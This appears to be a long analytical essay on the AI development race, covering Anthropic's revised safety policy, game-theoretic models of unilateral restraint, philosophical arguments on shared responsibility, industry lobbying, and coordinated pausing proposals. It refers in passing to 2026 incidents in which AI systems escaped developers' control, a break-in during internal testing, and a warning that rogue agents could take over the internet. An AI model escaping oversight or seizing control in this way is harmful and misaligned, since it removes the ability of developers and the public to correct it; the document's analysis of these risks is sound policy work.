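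The critics are right that the new promises require no delay in a close race with a careless rival, but they overstate their case against the rest of the policy. Anthropic's commitments to keep its present protections, publish Risk Reports and protect staff who report violations do not depend on what rivals do. Williams and Freund found that version 3 lowered none of the protections already in place. The objection that Anthropic can rewrite its new promise applies equally to the old one, which it rewrote in February 2026.

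Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later accepted it, with reservations. They saw three choices for Anthropic: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exit clause, or drop it and explain why. Using the exit clause would have tempted the company to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. They preferred dropping the promise and explaining why, which they considered the most honest choice. Because they had already thought a real pause unlikely, they believed less had been lost than others did.

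They also list promises Anthropic could still make without waiting for anyone else. It could set a minimum number of staff or a minimum budget for its safety goals, or require the board to approve the release of any model above a certain level. Both would cost little. They argue that if Anthropic believes only strong regulation can solve the problem, then by its own reasoning it should campaign harder for regulation than it has.

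### Restraint in Gan's model

Anthropic predicts that the world may become less safe if one developer holds back and the others don't. Gan calculated what happens in that case in the racing model described earlier, in which three equal developers each put 50% of their computing power into research and the chance of catastrophe is 75%.

If one of the three developers cuts its research to 0.06%, the level that would be best for all three together, its rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. A rule holding all three to 0.06% would lower that chance to 6%, so the lone developer achieves 27% of the reduction in risk that the rule would. A milder cut achieves a similar fraction. If one developer cuts its research to 10%, its rivals cut theirs to 46% and the risk falls to 68%, compared with a risk of 52% if all three cut to 10%.

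Most of the improvement comes from the restrained developer's own systems, which account for a third of the danger at the start. If its rivals had stayed at 50%, Gan's figures imply a risk of about 61%, so their response contributes only the last four points of the improvement. In the model, cutting research from 50% to 35% delays the rivals by only two months, because growing computing power makes up for much of the cut.

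Gan's formulas also show how much a developer loses by holding back. The next table gives each developer's expected payoff, calculated from those formulas, with the payoff from racing set at 1.

| Case | Restrained developer | Each rival | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 1 | 1 | 75% |
| One cuts its research to 0.06% | 0.8 | 2.1 | 57% |
| A common rule cuts all three to 0.06% | 3.3 | 3.3 | 6% |

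In the model, a developer that holds back alone finishes about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the commercial prize drops from 33% to about 1%. It benefits from the lower risk of catastrophe, but not enough to offset that loss. Its rivals benefit from both the lower risk and the reduced competition, and their expected payoff doubles. Leaving aside benefits to the public, most of the gain from holding back alone therefore goes to competitors. The model omits earnings from customers during the race, so a real developer that used its computing power to serve customers might lose less.

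These results support Anthropic's claim that a developer that holds back alone gives up a lot and achieves much less than a common rule would, but not the claim that holding back alone makes the world less safe. Even if both rivals reacted by putting 95% of their computing power into research, the most the model allows, the risk would be about 68%, still below the original 75%.

The risk can rise only through something that Gan's model leaves out. The developers in the model are identical, so a careless company cannot take over from a careful one. They also learn only from their own safety research, so rivals lose nothing when a careful developer does less of it. Anthropic's prediction assumes that it is more careful than its rivals and that its safety research helps them. The safety grades described earlier give some support to the first assumption. To support the second, Anthropic would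 have to show that others use its research and that a pause would reduce that research. It might not, because a developer that stopped building stronger models could move some of its staff and computing power to safety.

### When rivals speed up instead

In Gan's model, rivals do not always slow down when one developer holds back. Each rival becomes more likely to win the prize, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason for caution. But as long as its chance of winning is below one half, a small increase in speed also raises that chance by more than it would have before.

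For a small act of restraint among developers that are otherwise level, caution wins if

*Π*/*B* > *N*(*N* − 2)

Here *Π* is the value of the prize, *B* is what each developer is worth without it, and *N* is the number of developers. With two developers, the rival always slows down, because any prize is large enough. With three, the rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times *B*. This threshold rises to eight times *B* with four developers and fifteen times *B* with five.

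Gan assumed a prize of exactly three times *B*, so in the main scenario rivals don't respond to a tiny cut by one developer and slow down only when the cut is large. If the real prize is smaller, or there are more serious competitors, a modest slowdown by one company could make the others speed up. Nobody knows the value of the prize, and it may depend on how easily customers can switch between companies' models.

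Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic. In their model, developers can sometimes benefit from committing themselves to slower, safer work. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, competitors should respond to such a commitment by slowing down too, which can leave every company better off. In their abstract, the researchers write more cautiously that commitment devices can improve welfare "in some environments".

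Their result requires rivals to believe that the company will stay slow even when it would gain by going faster. A policy that Anthropic has revised eight times since 2023, including five times in 2026, gives them little reason to believe this. Gan's calculation also assumes a firm commitment, since it holds the restrained developer at its chosen level whatever happens. The 27% figure therefore describes a developer that cannot change its mind. A developer would probably influence its rivals less if they expected it to give up next quarter.

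### What "much less than a common rule" permits

Gan's comparison is a good reason to want a common rule, which would remove another 51 percentage points of risk, but it is no reason to call restraint by a single developer pointless. In the same model, such restraint lowers the risk by 18 points, almost as much as the 21 points from requiring all three developers to spend a quarter of their computing power on safety.

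The comparison also concerns only research speed. A developer can monitor its own models whether or not its rivals hold back, so the comparison does not justify neglecting monitoring. Anthropic's policy is mostly consistent with this, since it lists monitoring among the things the company will do regardless.

The 27% figure also does not apply to any actual company, because the model assumes that all developers are equally dangerous and that the restrained one almost stops its research for years. When some developers are more dangerous than others, as in the earlier worked example, the effect of restraint depends heavily on which one holds back. A pause of a few weeks would bring smaller benefits, but the developer would also give up much less.

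### Did anyone follow OpenAI's pauses?

OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 were poor tests of how rivals respond when a competitor stops. The first lasted about two weeks, but the company disclosed it only on 18 August, so rivals had little chance to react during it. The second ended on 1 October after 11 days, which is hardly long enough for another company to change a training plan made months before.

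There is no public information on whether rivals slowed down during either pause. Developers do not publish how fast their training is progressing, and release dates reflect decisions made much earlier. An answer would require records of each company's computing use before, during and after the pauses. Even if computing use fell during a pause, the cause would be unclear, because Anthropic and Meta were dealing with escapes of their own at the time.

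Rivals did copy a different step when Anthropic and Meta searched their own records after OpenAI's break-in and reported what they found. Such a search does not give away a lead, and a company that skips it risks learning of its own accident from somebody else. But Anthropic and Meta were reacting to an accident, so this is weak evidence that they would follow a competitor's voluntary restraint.

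A better test began on 30 November 2026, when Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic was postponing pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that, according to Amodei, the company mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said no particular security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones.

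Nine months before the delay, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, so the delay is some evidence for Karnofsky's view that a company may hold back without having promised to. It also shows that a leading developer can choose a delay of this length while its competitors continue. In Gan's model, falling six weeks behind two equally advanced rivals would lower a developer's chance of winning the prize only from 33% to about 31%. If Anthropic starts the run in January as planned, the episode will provide little evidence about longer delays, which set a developer back further.

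OpenAI proposed limits for everyone within hours, but it did not announce a matching delay that day in the part of its reply that drew most attention. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for deliberate limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, but also says that building smarter AI is imperative. As summarised in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company argues that a developer holding back alone can lose ground, and says that its own pause hurt it competitively. Anthropic gave the same reason in February. Only days have passed since OpenAI's proposal, too few to tell whether any rival will change its plans.

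### Do safety practices spread by example?

If others copy a developer that holds back, its example might matter more than the risk it removes directly. Anthropic hoped for this from the start and called it a "race to the top". Its main evidence is the spread of safety frameworks. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind both adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own, and that some companies now use similar filters against biological weapons.

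The dates fit well with the idea that OpenAI followed Anthropic's lead. OpenAI (2023) introduced the first version of its framework on 18 December 2023, three months after Anthropic's. Google DeepMind did not introduce its own until May 2024. By early 2026, when Williams and Freund wrote, eleven companies had followed Anthropic.

The order of events does not prove that Anthropic's example led other companies to publish frameworks. Karnofsky developed the idea with METR in 2023, and METR promoted it to the industry, so other companies may have taken it from the same source as Anthropic. Governments were also asking for such policies. In May 2024, the month Google DeepMind published its framework, 16 companies at a summit in Seoul each promised to publish a framework. Anthropic's example probably helped by showing that a company could publish one and stay competitive, but nobody has measured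 how much.

California, New York and the European Union now require large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks. Anthropic says voluntary frameworks, including its own, informed those rules. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet the Californian and European requirements. If Anthropic is right about its influence, one developer's voluntary practice helped shape rules that bind its competitors, including any that would not have adopted the practice by choice.

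The practice of publishing a safety framework spread most easily, and it barely slows a company down. The protections in these frameworks differ widely, as the Future of Life Institute's grades showed. Clauses that let a company loosen its commitments because of its rivals also spread. Anthropic widened its clause in October 2024, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI had their own by the following April. They may have copied Anthropic or faced the same pressure.

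Williams and Freund worry that other companies will copy version 3 in the same selective way. Many modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and they could now cite it to justify weakening their promises to pause, without adopting the Risk Reports and public safety goals that Anthropic introduced to compensate. Future revisions will show whether competitors that drop their promises also start publishing reports on their unreleased models, as Anthropic did, or are only using version 3 as an excuse.

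## If no developer can fix a problem alone, what does each still owe?

A developer that cannot end a race by itself may conclude that it owes nothing more. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing industry consensus that progress might soon have to slow, but that no developer could risk slowing down alone. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, was blunter in September, speaking for himself. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Marks wrote that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, but keep building it because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

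### "If we stopped, someone worse would do it"

The reasoning behind this fear has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If we stopped, others would carry on.
2. The result would be no better than if we had continued.
3. Nobody has to refrain from something when refraining does not help.
4. So we do not have to stop.

Some developers go further and claim that the result would be worse if they stopped, because whoever took their place would be less careful. If that is true, they have a reason to continue as well as permission.

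If one developer stopped, others would probably carry on, at least for a while, since they have their own money, staff and models. But they might slow down, or stop later. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, whom thezvi quotes, thinks that one person or company stopping makes it easier for others to stop. He denies that developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, because he thinks the situation has become so dangerous that stopping alone is rational, though he adds that this depends on how great the danger is. Nobody has properly tested his prediction, so the claim that others would carry on is a forecast, and the developer making it has an interest in believing it.

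The claim that the result would be no better is weaker. In Gan's model, one developer's restraint lowers the risk of catastrophe even though its rivals keep racing. A developer can miss this by confusing "the race would go on" with "nobody would be safer". Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) discusses this confusion. A donation to famine relief will not end a famine, but it may save somebody's life, and that life is no less important because the famine is large.

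Glover also considers harms too small for anyone to notice. Suppose 100 armed bandits raid a village where 100 people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's plate. Each plate holds 100 beans. A week later the bandits feel guilty, so each one instead takes one bean from every plate. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit leaves believing he has harmed nobody, yet the villagers have again lost their lunch. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the noticeable harm to each villager. He calls this the principle of divisibility.

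The principle does not apply where there is a sharp threshold. In an election, for example, an extra vote for a candidate who has already won changes nothing. Only some AI risks work this way. A second carelessly developed model may add little to the danger of misuse, but accident risks at separate companies roughly add up.

A small chance of making a difference may also matter a lot. Derek Parfit (1984), in *Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, argued that people are wrong to ignore tiny chances when the stakes are very high. A nuclear engineer should worry about a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people, even though it may be silly to worry about the same chance of killing one. By the same reasoning, a developer whose restraint would lower the chance of a million deaths by only one in a thousand would still save a thousand lives on average.

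Glover's main reply to the excuse is that refusing has side effects. He imagines a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons because somebody else would take it otherwise. Even if the weapons would be just as deadly either way, the scientist could have done useful research instead. Refusing on principle might also influence colleagues, and would let the scientist campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite. A developer that stops building stronger models can likewise put its staff to work on safety, and speak about the danger without seeming to profit from it. But Glover admits that side effects don't always settle the matter. For a scientist with no influence, a large family and no other job offers, the salary might outweigh any good that refusing would do.

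### When refraining really does not help

If a developer has counted all these effects and its restraint would still achieve nothing, Glover accepts the excuse. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) explains that he judges acts by their consequences, so he thinks an act that truly makes no difference is not wrong. It also describes his worry that people who believed this would use bad arguments to excuse terrible behaviour.

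A common reply is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover thinks relying on this question can lead to disaster, because it ignores what other people actually do. If a country in a nuclear stand-off asked only what would happen if everyone disarmed, it might disarm alone and be destroyed.

In 1984, Parfit argued against the excuse that one's own act made no difference. He imagined two gunmen who shoot the same person at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed. If only the effects of single acts count, neither gunman did anything wrong, which is absurd. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it does no harm by itself.

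Parfit limited the group that does the harm to the smallest one whose members could have prevented it by all acting differently. In his example of the two gunmen, the victim would have survived if both gunmen and Fred Astaire had all acted differently. That does not make Astaire a murderer, because the gunmen could have prevented the death without him. Likewise, if the three leading developers could together prevent a catastrophe by holding back, a small company with much weaker models is outside the group.

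Four years later, in a rough draft titled *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) wrote that he had been wrong to think we ever need to appeal to the effects of what people do together. He now explained the gunmen's guilt by what each had reason to believe when he acted. If neither knew about the other, each expected his own shot to kill. If they had planned the murder together, each did wrong when he agreed to the plan, because his agreement made the other more likely to shoot.

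Each developer that entered the field or sped up gave the others a reason to hurry, even though they never agreed to race. Anthropic's founders, for example, left OpenAI in 2021 and started a competitor. A company that now says the race would continue without it may have helped make that true, and it should answer for its earlier decision to enter or speed up as well as its present decision to continue.

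Parfit also argues in his draft that, even without any plan, each person ought to hold back if doing so has no downside and there is the slightest chance that enough others will do the same. If holding back does have a downside, each person has to weigh it against the chance of success.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe is 20% if all developers race and 5% if all hold back, and that one developer's restraint achieves nothing unless its rivals follow. If there is a 1 in 50 chance that they will, its restraint lowers the risk by 0.3 percentage points on average. For a catastrophe that would kill a million people, that saves an average of 3,000 lives. But suppose that when the rivals do not follow, a less careful company takes the lead and adds 0.5 percentage points to the risk. This raises the risk by 0.49 points on average, more than the 0.3 points gained. So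 a developer can justify continuing to race on the grounds that someone worse would take the lead, but it needs evidence that its rivals are more dangerous and that its own restraint would help them.

### If every developer says it

Thompson objects that this excuse would clear everyone at once, and the objection is especially strong when developers make the excuse about one another. Each may be right that the others would carry on, but that is only partly outside the developers' control, because each carries on expecting the others to do the same. Together they may build something they would all prefer nobody built.

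The claim that someone worse would take a developer's place fails for a simpler reason. If every developer claims to be more careful than all the others, at most one can be right. The least careful developer cannot use the argument at all, because any other developer that took its place would be more careful.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said its staff believed that no rival would act as responsibly as they would, so they had to get there first. Anthropic did get the best overall grade in the Future of Life Institute's safety index, but that grade was only a C+, and a company can be safer than its rivals without being safe enough to win.

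None of this proves that each developer must stop immediately. Parfit allows in his draft that each person may act rightly, given what the others do, while the group acts wrongly. But then somebody has to get the developers to act together.

### Can rivals be responsible as a group?

No board has authority over all the frontier developers, so blaming them as a group for what they fail to do together may seem to make no sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a long dispute over whether such groups can be responsible and, if so, what each member would have to answer for.

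In 1970 the philosopher Virginia Held argued that even a random collection of people can be responsible. In her best-known example, strangers in a subway car watch one passenger beat up another. Held would blame them for doing nothing, because they could stop the attack and any reasonable person can see what to do. *Collective Responsibilities* changes the case so that the attacker is much stronger than any one passenger and only joint action would work.

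Held's other main example is closer to AI. Three passers-by find a man trapped under a collapsed building. Together they could free him in more than one way, but they cannot agree on which, and he dies. Held blames them for failing to form a group that could decide, but not for failing to carry out a particular rescue, since none was obviously right.

AI developers have less excuse than these strangers, because there are only a few leading companies, their executives know one another, and they have had years to talk. Researchers disagree about how slowly AI should advance and how to measure its speed, so it would be unfair to blame developers for not adopting one particular limit. But they can still be blamed for having no way to agree on any limit. That is the most natural charge against them, and Held makes the same one against the passers-by.

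The comparison is imperfect, because Held's strangers all want the victim to survive and each would gladly help if the others did, as in the stag hunt described earlier. If developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, each gains by going ahead while the others hold back. That makes organising harder, though people often have duties that go against their interests.

The philosopher Stephanie Collins avoids blaming an unorganised group. *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* starts from the principle that nobody can have a duty to do what they cannot do. A single passenger cannot overpower the attacker, and the passengers are not yet a group that can have duties. But each passenger can take steps towards forming one, for example by shouting "You take his left arm!" Collins holds that individuals can have a duty to take such steps, and that the group has a duty to act once it exists.

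Collins's later work describes these steps in more detail. In *Beyond Individualism*, she argues that people should signal their willingness to coordinate when they could do more good together than separately. According to a review of her book *Group Duties*, the members of an unorganised group should also respond to one another with the aim of producing the result or forming a group that can. This duty applies when no other group is better able to meet the need.

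For a developer, signalling willingness could mean publishing the exact terms on which it would slow down, so that a rival can accept them. Responding to others could mean answering a rival's offer, or promising not to overtake a rival while it pauses. If a government is better placed to solve the problem, developers may have to help it rather than try to replace it.

### Dividing a shared task

Collins's duties fall on everyone in the group, but some members can do much more than others. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young developed a way to divide such a task in a 2006 article and in her posthumous 2011 book, *Responsibility for Justice*.

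Young's main example was clothing made in sweatshops. A factory owner who locks the fire exits is to blame. But brands, shoppers and governments also keep the system going, mostly through ordinary, lawful acts. Under her social connection model, everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust structure shares responsibility for changing it. This responsibility is mainly forward-looking, and people can meet it only by acting with others.

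Young suggested four factors to help judge what each party should do. Power is the party's influence over the structure, and privilege is what it gains from the structure. Interest is how much it stands to gain from change. Collective ability is how easily it can act through existing organisations, such as unions or shareholder groups. Young gave no formula for combining them. The table applies them to the AI race, which she did not write about.

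| Party | Power | Privilege | Interest in change | Collective ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developer | High: rivals try to match its pace | High: sales, investment and prestige | Mixed: it fears a catastrophe but also fears losing its lead | High: rivals and governments pay attention to its proposals |
| Trailing developer | Low over the pace of the frontier, but sometimes high over misuse | Lower | Mixed: a slower leader is easier to catch, but a common rule might keep it behind | Moderate: it can promise not to exploit a pause |
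| Investor | Moderate to high, depending on its stake | High: it profits if AI companies grow | Depends on what it owns | Moderate: it can act with other shareholders |
| Government | Highest: it can bind every developer in its territory | Moderate: tax revenue and military advantage | Mixed: its citizens bear the risk, but it wants to stay ahead of other countries | Highest: it can pass laws and negotiate treaties |
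| Engineer | Low alone | High pay and often shares | Mixed: personal safety against a career | Moderate: colleagues can act together |

A leading developer has a lot of power and gains a lot from the race, so it should propose limits and spend money and influence on getting them adopted. A trailing developer cannot slow progress at the frontier, but it can bring its safeguards up to the leader's standard, which matters because attackers look for the weakest model. Governments bear the most responsibility for making common rules, because no company can compel its competitors to follow them.

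An investor who owns shares in only one developer wants it to win, but an investor with equal stakes in all the leading developers gains nothing when one wins at another's expense, and loses if any of them causes a catastrophe. The second investor has good reason to ask all of them to slow down, and may have enough votes to influence them.

Guilty people can also use shared responsibility to avoid blame. The philosopher Hannah Arendt warned that where all are guilty, nobody is. If everyone from the chief executive to the customer is responsible for the race, a company can admit its share without changing anything.

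Young kept blame for identifiable wrongs and added shared responsibility to it. On that view, OpenAI cannot shift blame for failing to monitor its security tests onto the industry. But Young was reluctant to blame people for neglecting the shared task, partly because blame makes them defensive. In the foreword to Young's book, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected that people who know they have a task and keep neglecting it deserve blame. Nussbaum's view suits AI developers better because they have more power and information than a shopper buying a shirt, and several have publicly acknowledged the problem. Calling their share of the task a responsibility also means little if they can keep putting it off without blame.

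### Which laws did developers support?

A developer that says it would take more care if its rivals had to as well should support a rule that binds them all, since such a rule could provide what it is asking for. This part of its responsibility is easy to check. It may oppose a badly written rule, but it should then propose another that would bind everyone about as tightly. If it opposes every binding rule, competition was probably not its only reason for taking risks.

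Supporting a law proves less if the company already does what the law requires. This applies to part of Anthropic's record for 2025. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that Anthropic helped pass SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and, in early 2026, SB 315 in Illinois. He describes these as transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents. Anthropic was already publishing much of this. Amodei also opposed a proposal in Congress to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, which the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025.

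Amodei's essay goes on to propose more demanding rules. Independent testers would examine every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block the release of a model that failed. He says Anthropic will back the proposal with substantial funding. The proposal fits Anthropic's complaint about careless competitors, because it would hold them to a minimum standard. However, the power to block releases would not by itself have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during internal testing.

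*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a forum discussion, summarises a critic's accusation that Anthropic lobbies against strong regulation. In the best-known episode, in 2024, Anthropic asked California to weaken SB 1047, a strict bill, by removing most of the state's power to act before harm occurred. After amendments, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the governor vetoed it. Amodei says Anthropic sought the changes because the risks were then too unclear for lawmakers to target well. That argument is reasonable, but a company that simply wanted to avoid regulation could also have made it.

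OpenAI's record in 2025 is harder to reconcile with a plea for common rules. In March it asked the White House to protect AI companies from burdensome state laws in exchange for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. In August it urged California's governor to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Its president, Greg Brockman, was an early backer of Leading the Future, a political fund that launched that month with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI regulation. Brockman gave his own money, so OpenAI does not bear the same responsibility for the fund as for its own letters.

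In March 2025, Google asked the White House to override state laws on frontier AI. In September, Meta set up a fund to support state candidates who favoured the industry. The companies had a fair point that one national rule would be simpler than fifty state ones, and it would bind their American rivals more evenly. But Congress had passed no national rule for frontier AI, so removing the state laws first would have left developers with fewer common rules.

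OpenAI has since moved closer to Anthropic. By September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, was welcoming federal safety standards, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A better test will come when lawmakers write standards that would delay one of OpenAI's products. Public positions also leave out what lobbyists say in private meetings, so even a consistent public record is incomplete evidence.

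### Signing, resigning or staying

Employees can make a similar excuse, since a developer can usually hire someone else. On 28 July 2026, staff at competing developers tried acting together. Their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", said that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the American government to support an international effort to build them.

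thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures the next day and reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the statement. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy and had talked to many of them, said they did not want a pause but did want the option of one.

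This is close to what Collins asks of people in an unorganised group. The signers told their counterparts at rival companies that they were willing to coordinate, and named the tools they lacked. But none of them promised to do anything if those tools were built. Signing also carried little risk, at least at OpenAI and Anthropic, because both companies endorsed the statement. Drake Thomas, a signer at Anthropic, was more specific about how he would use a slower pace, for instance to improve methods of understanding what happens inside models and to build up independent auditing.

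Coxon's resignation in early September cost him more. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any shares. He still owned shares in OpenAI. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he worried about the future because under pressure to race "you have to cut corners". His resignation is therefore better evidence of what one insider feared than of any particular lapse.

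Coxon asked other researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway", or use the moment to demand different conditions. Anthropic could presumably replace him, but the side effects Glover describes were unusually large in his case. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Within days, leaders of several developers said AI should slow down. It is hard to know how much Coxon influenced them, since the summer's escapes had already alarmed the industry. On the Sunday before the resignation, OpenAI's chief scientist had also called for voluntary slowing and binding rules.

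Other employees have spoken out without leaving. Marks did so in reply to Coxon, as did Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning AI far more capable than people.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) why he was joining Anthropic despite similar fears. He thought AI had a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. But he expected to do some good by helping design the character of Anthropic's models. He also thought people inside a developer could help restrain the industry, for example by sharing evidence of danger and supporting regulation. He didn't know the details of Anthropic's lobbying, but thought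 it plausible that he would have pushed harder for regulation than the company had.

As a precaution, Carlsmith agreed with Anthropic beforehand that he needed its approval only for public writing about his work there, and he said that losing the freedom to write would be a strong reason to leave. He was less sure what to do about shares in the company, which would lose value if he persuaded it to drop out of the race. He planned to accept them at first and reconsider later. Some readers objected that owning shares could bias his judgment without his noticing. Another pointed out that colleagues may listen more closely to someone who stands to lose money by arguing for caution.

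Glover's scientist might also have taken the weapons job to hold the project back by working slowly. Glover thought such a plan would require constant deception, which tends to spread to the rest of a person's life. Carlsmith avoided that problem by publishing his doubts before he started, but he still has to show that his presence makes a difference. An engineer who stays because a replacement would be worse should be able to name something the replacement would not have done, such as reporting a fault or refusing to approve a test. An engineer who can name nothing after a year no longer has that reason to stay.

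## Can developers coordinate without being forced?

If developers have a duty to organise, they also need an arrangement that each of them will keep even when nobody can force them to. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then affiliated with OpenAI, set out five conditions that make such cooperation more likely.

They start from the same kind of payoff table as the two games described earlier. In the stag hunt, A did better by being careful if it thought B was more than 50% likely to be careful. The next table shows how each condition helps, using invented changes to those payoffs.

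| Condition | Meaning | Change to the stag hunt | Probability of B's care that A needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | A is more confident that B will be careful | None | Above 1/2, which A is now more likely to reach |
| Shared upside | Both gain more if both are careful | 4 becomes 5 | Above 1/3 |
| Low exposure | A loses less by being careful alone | 1 becomes 1.5 | Above 1/3 |
| Low advantage | A gains less by going fast while B is careful | 3 becomes 2 | Above 1/3 |
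| Shared downside | Both do worse if both go fast | 2 becomes 1.5 | Above 1/3 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, trust does not help until one of the payoffs changes, and some changes are not enough. If being careful alone were worth 2.5 instead of 1, A would be careful whenever B went fast, but still go fast whenever B was careful. Each developer would then hope that the other took the precautions, and more trust in B would make A less careful. Raising the value of mutual care works better. If it were worth 5 instead of 3, the dilemma would become a stag hunt.

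Some features of the AI race make voluntary coordination harder. When the leaders are close together, a developer gains more by going fast while the others hold back. A company that underestimates the danger sees little shared harm to avoid, and rivals who know this trust it less. It can also be unclear whether a developer has broken an agreement, since there is no obvious threshold for "enough" safety testing. On the other hand, developers deal with each other repeatedly, so each can reward others for being careful and punish them for being careless. They can also cooperate on safety while competing on everything else.

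### Four ways to pause together

In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed that developers all pause work on similar models when one developer's model is found to have dangerous abilities. Developers, or outsiders working for them, test frontier models for abilities such as finding flaws in software or helping to design biological weapons. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing that model and similar ones, restricts access to similar models already in use, and publishes no related research. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models. The first developer isolates the model, works out why it failed and adds protections. Work resumes only when the models meet a safety threshold, which Alaga and Schuett suggest might be stricter than the threshold for pausing.

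The scheme was meant for results roughly like OpenAI's finding in August 2026 that its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level. It would have required Anthropic and Google to hold back models of similar ability too.

The proposal has four versions, which differ mainly in who makes sure that developers comply.

| Version | Who enforces it | Main attraction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
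| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, though the public and whistleblowers can apply pressure | It needs no contract or law | One developer that ignores the pressure may be enough to cause severe harm |
| Pausing agreement | The other developers, through penalties in a contract | The promises are legally binding | It may break antitrust law, and a developer can pay the penalty and carry on |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor that tests everyone's models and decides when work may resume | Every model faces the same tests and thresholds | Developers must trust one auditor with decisions that could cost them billions |
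| Legal duty | A regulator that can investigate and fine | It covers developers that would not volunteer | Lawmakers have to pass it, or regulators have to stretch their existing powers |

Alaga and Schuett prefer every other option to voluntary pausing, and think the mutual auditor best balances what would help with what developers might accept. Using several auditors instead would give developers more choice, but a company that had fallen behind might try to trigger a pause to catch up.

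They don't specify what result counts as a failure or which models count as "similar", and a developer under pressure will be tempted to argue that its own model is different. They cite a survey in which 93% of 51 experts agreed that developers should pause on finding "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", but it is much easier to agree to that wording than to a numerical threshold.

### From an essay to an accord

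On 12 September 2026, three days after news spread of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, the leaders of the main American developers came close to agreeing in public. At 10 a.m. in Washington, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", a 3,800-word essay arguing that developers had to slow the growth of their models' abilities. He warned that rogue agents might be able to take over the whole internet within as little as six months.

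Elon Musk, who runs xAI and had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote an hour later that "Dario is right." At 12.30 p.m. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". In the evening Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, replied late that night. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that the statements were either an election stunt or a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from competitors.

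Although Sacks's challenge is a fair test for measures that a company can take alone, it doesn't reliably show whether a developer sincerely wants to slow down. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma would refuse to slow down first even if it wanted everyone to do so.

Anthropic took one step on its own. ABC News reported that Amodei committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. Altman called this a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators could provide some of the trust an agreement needs if they are allowed to tell rivals, or a common auditor, whether the company is keeping its commitments.

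The companies were also talking in private. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, relays a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks, so the talks began before Amodei's essay. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, compared the collaboration to airlines' cooperation on safety but gave no terms for slowing down.

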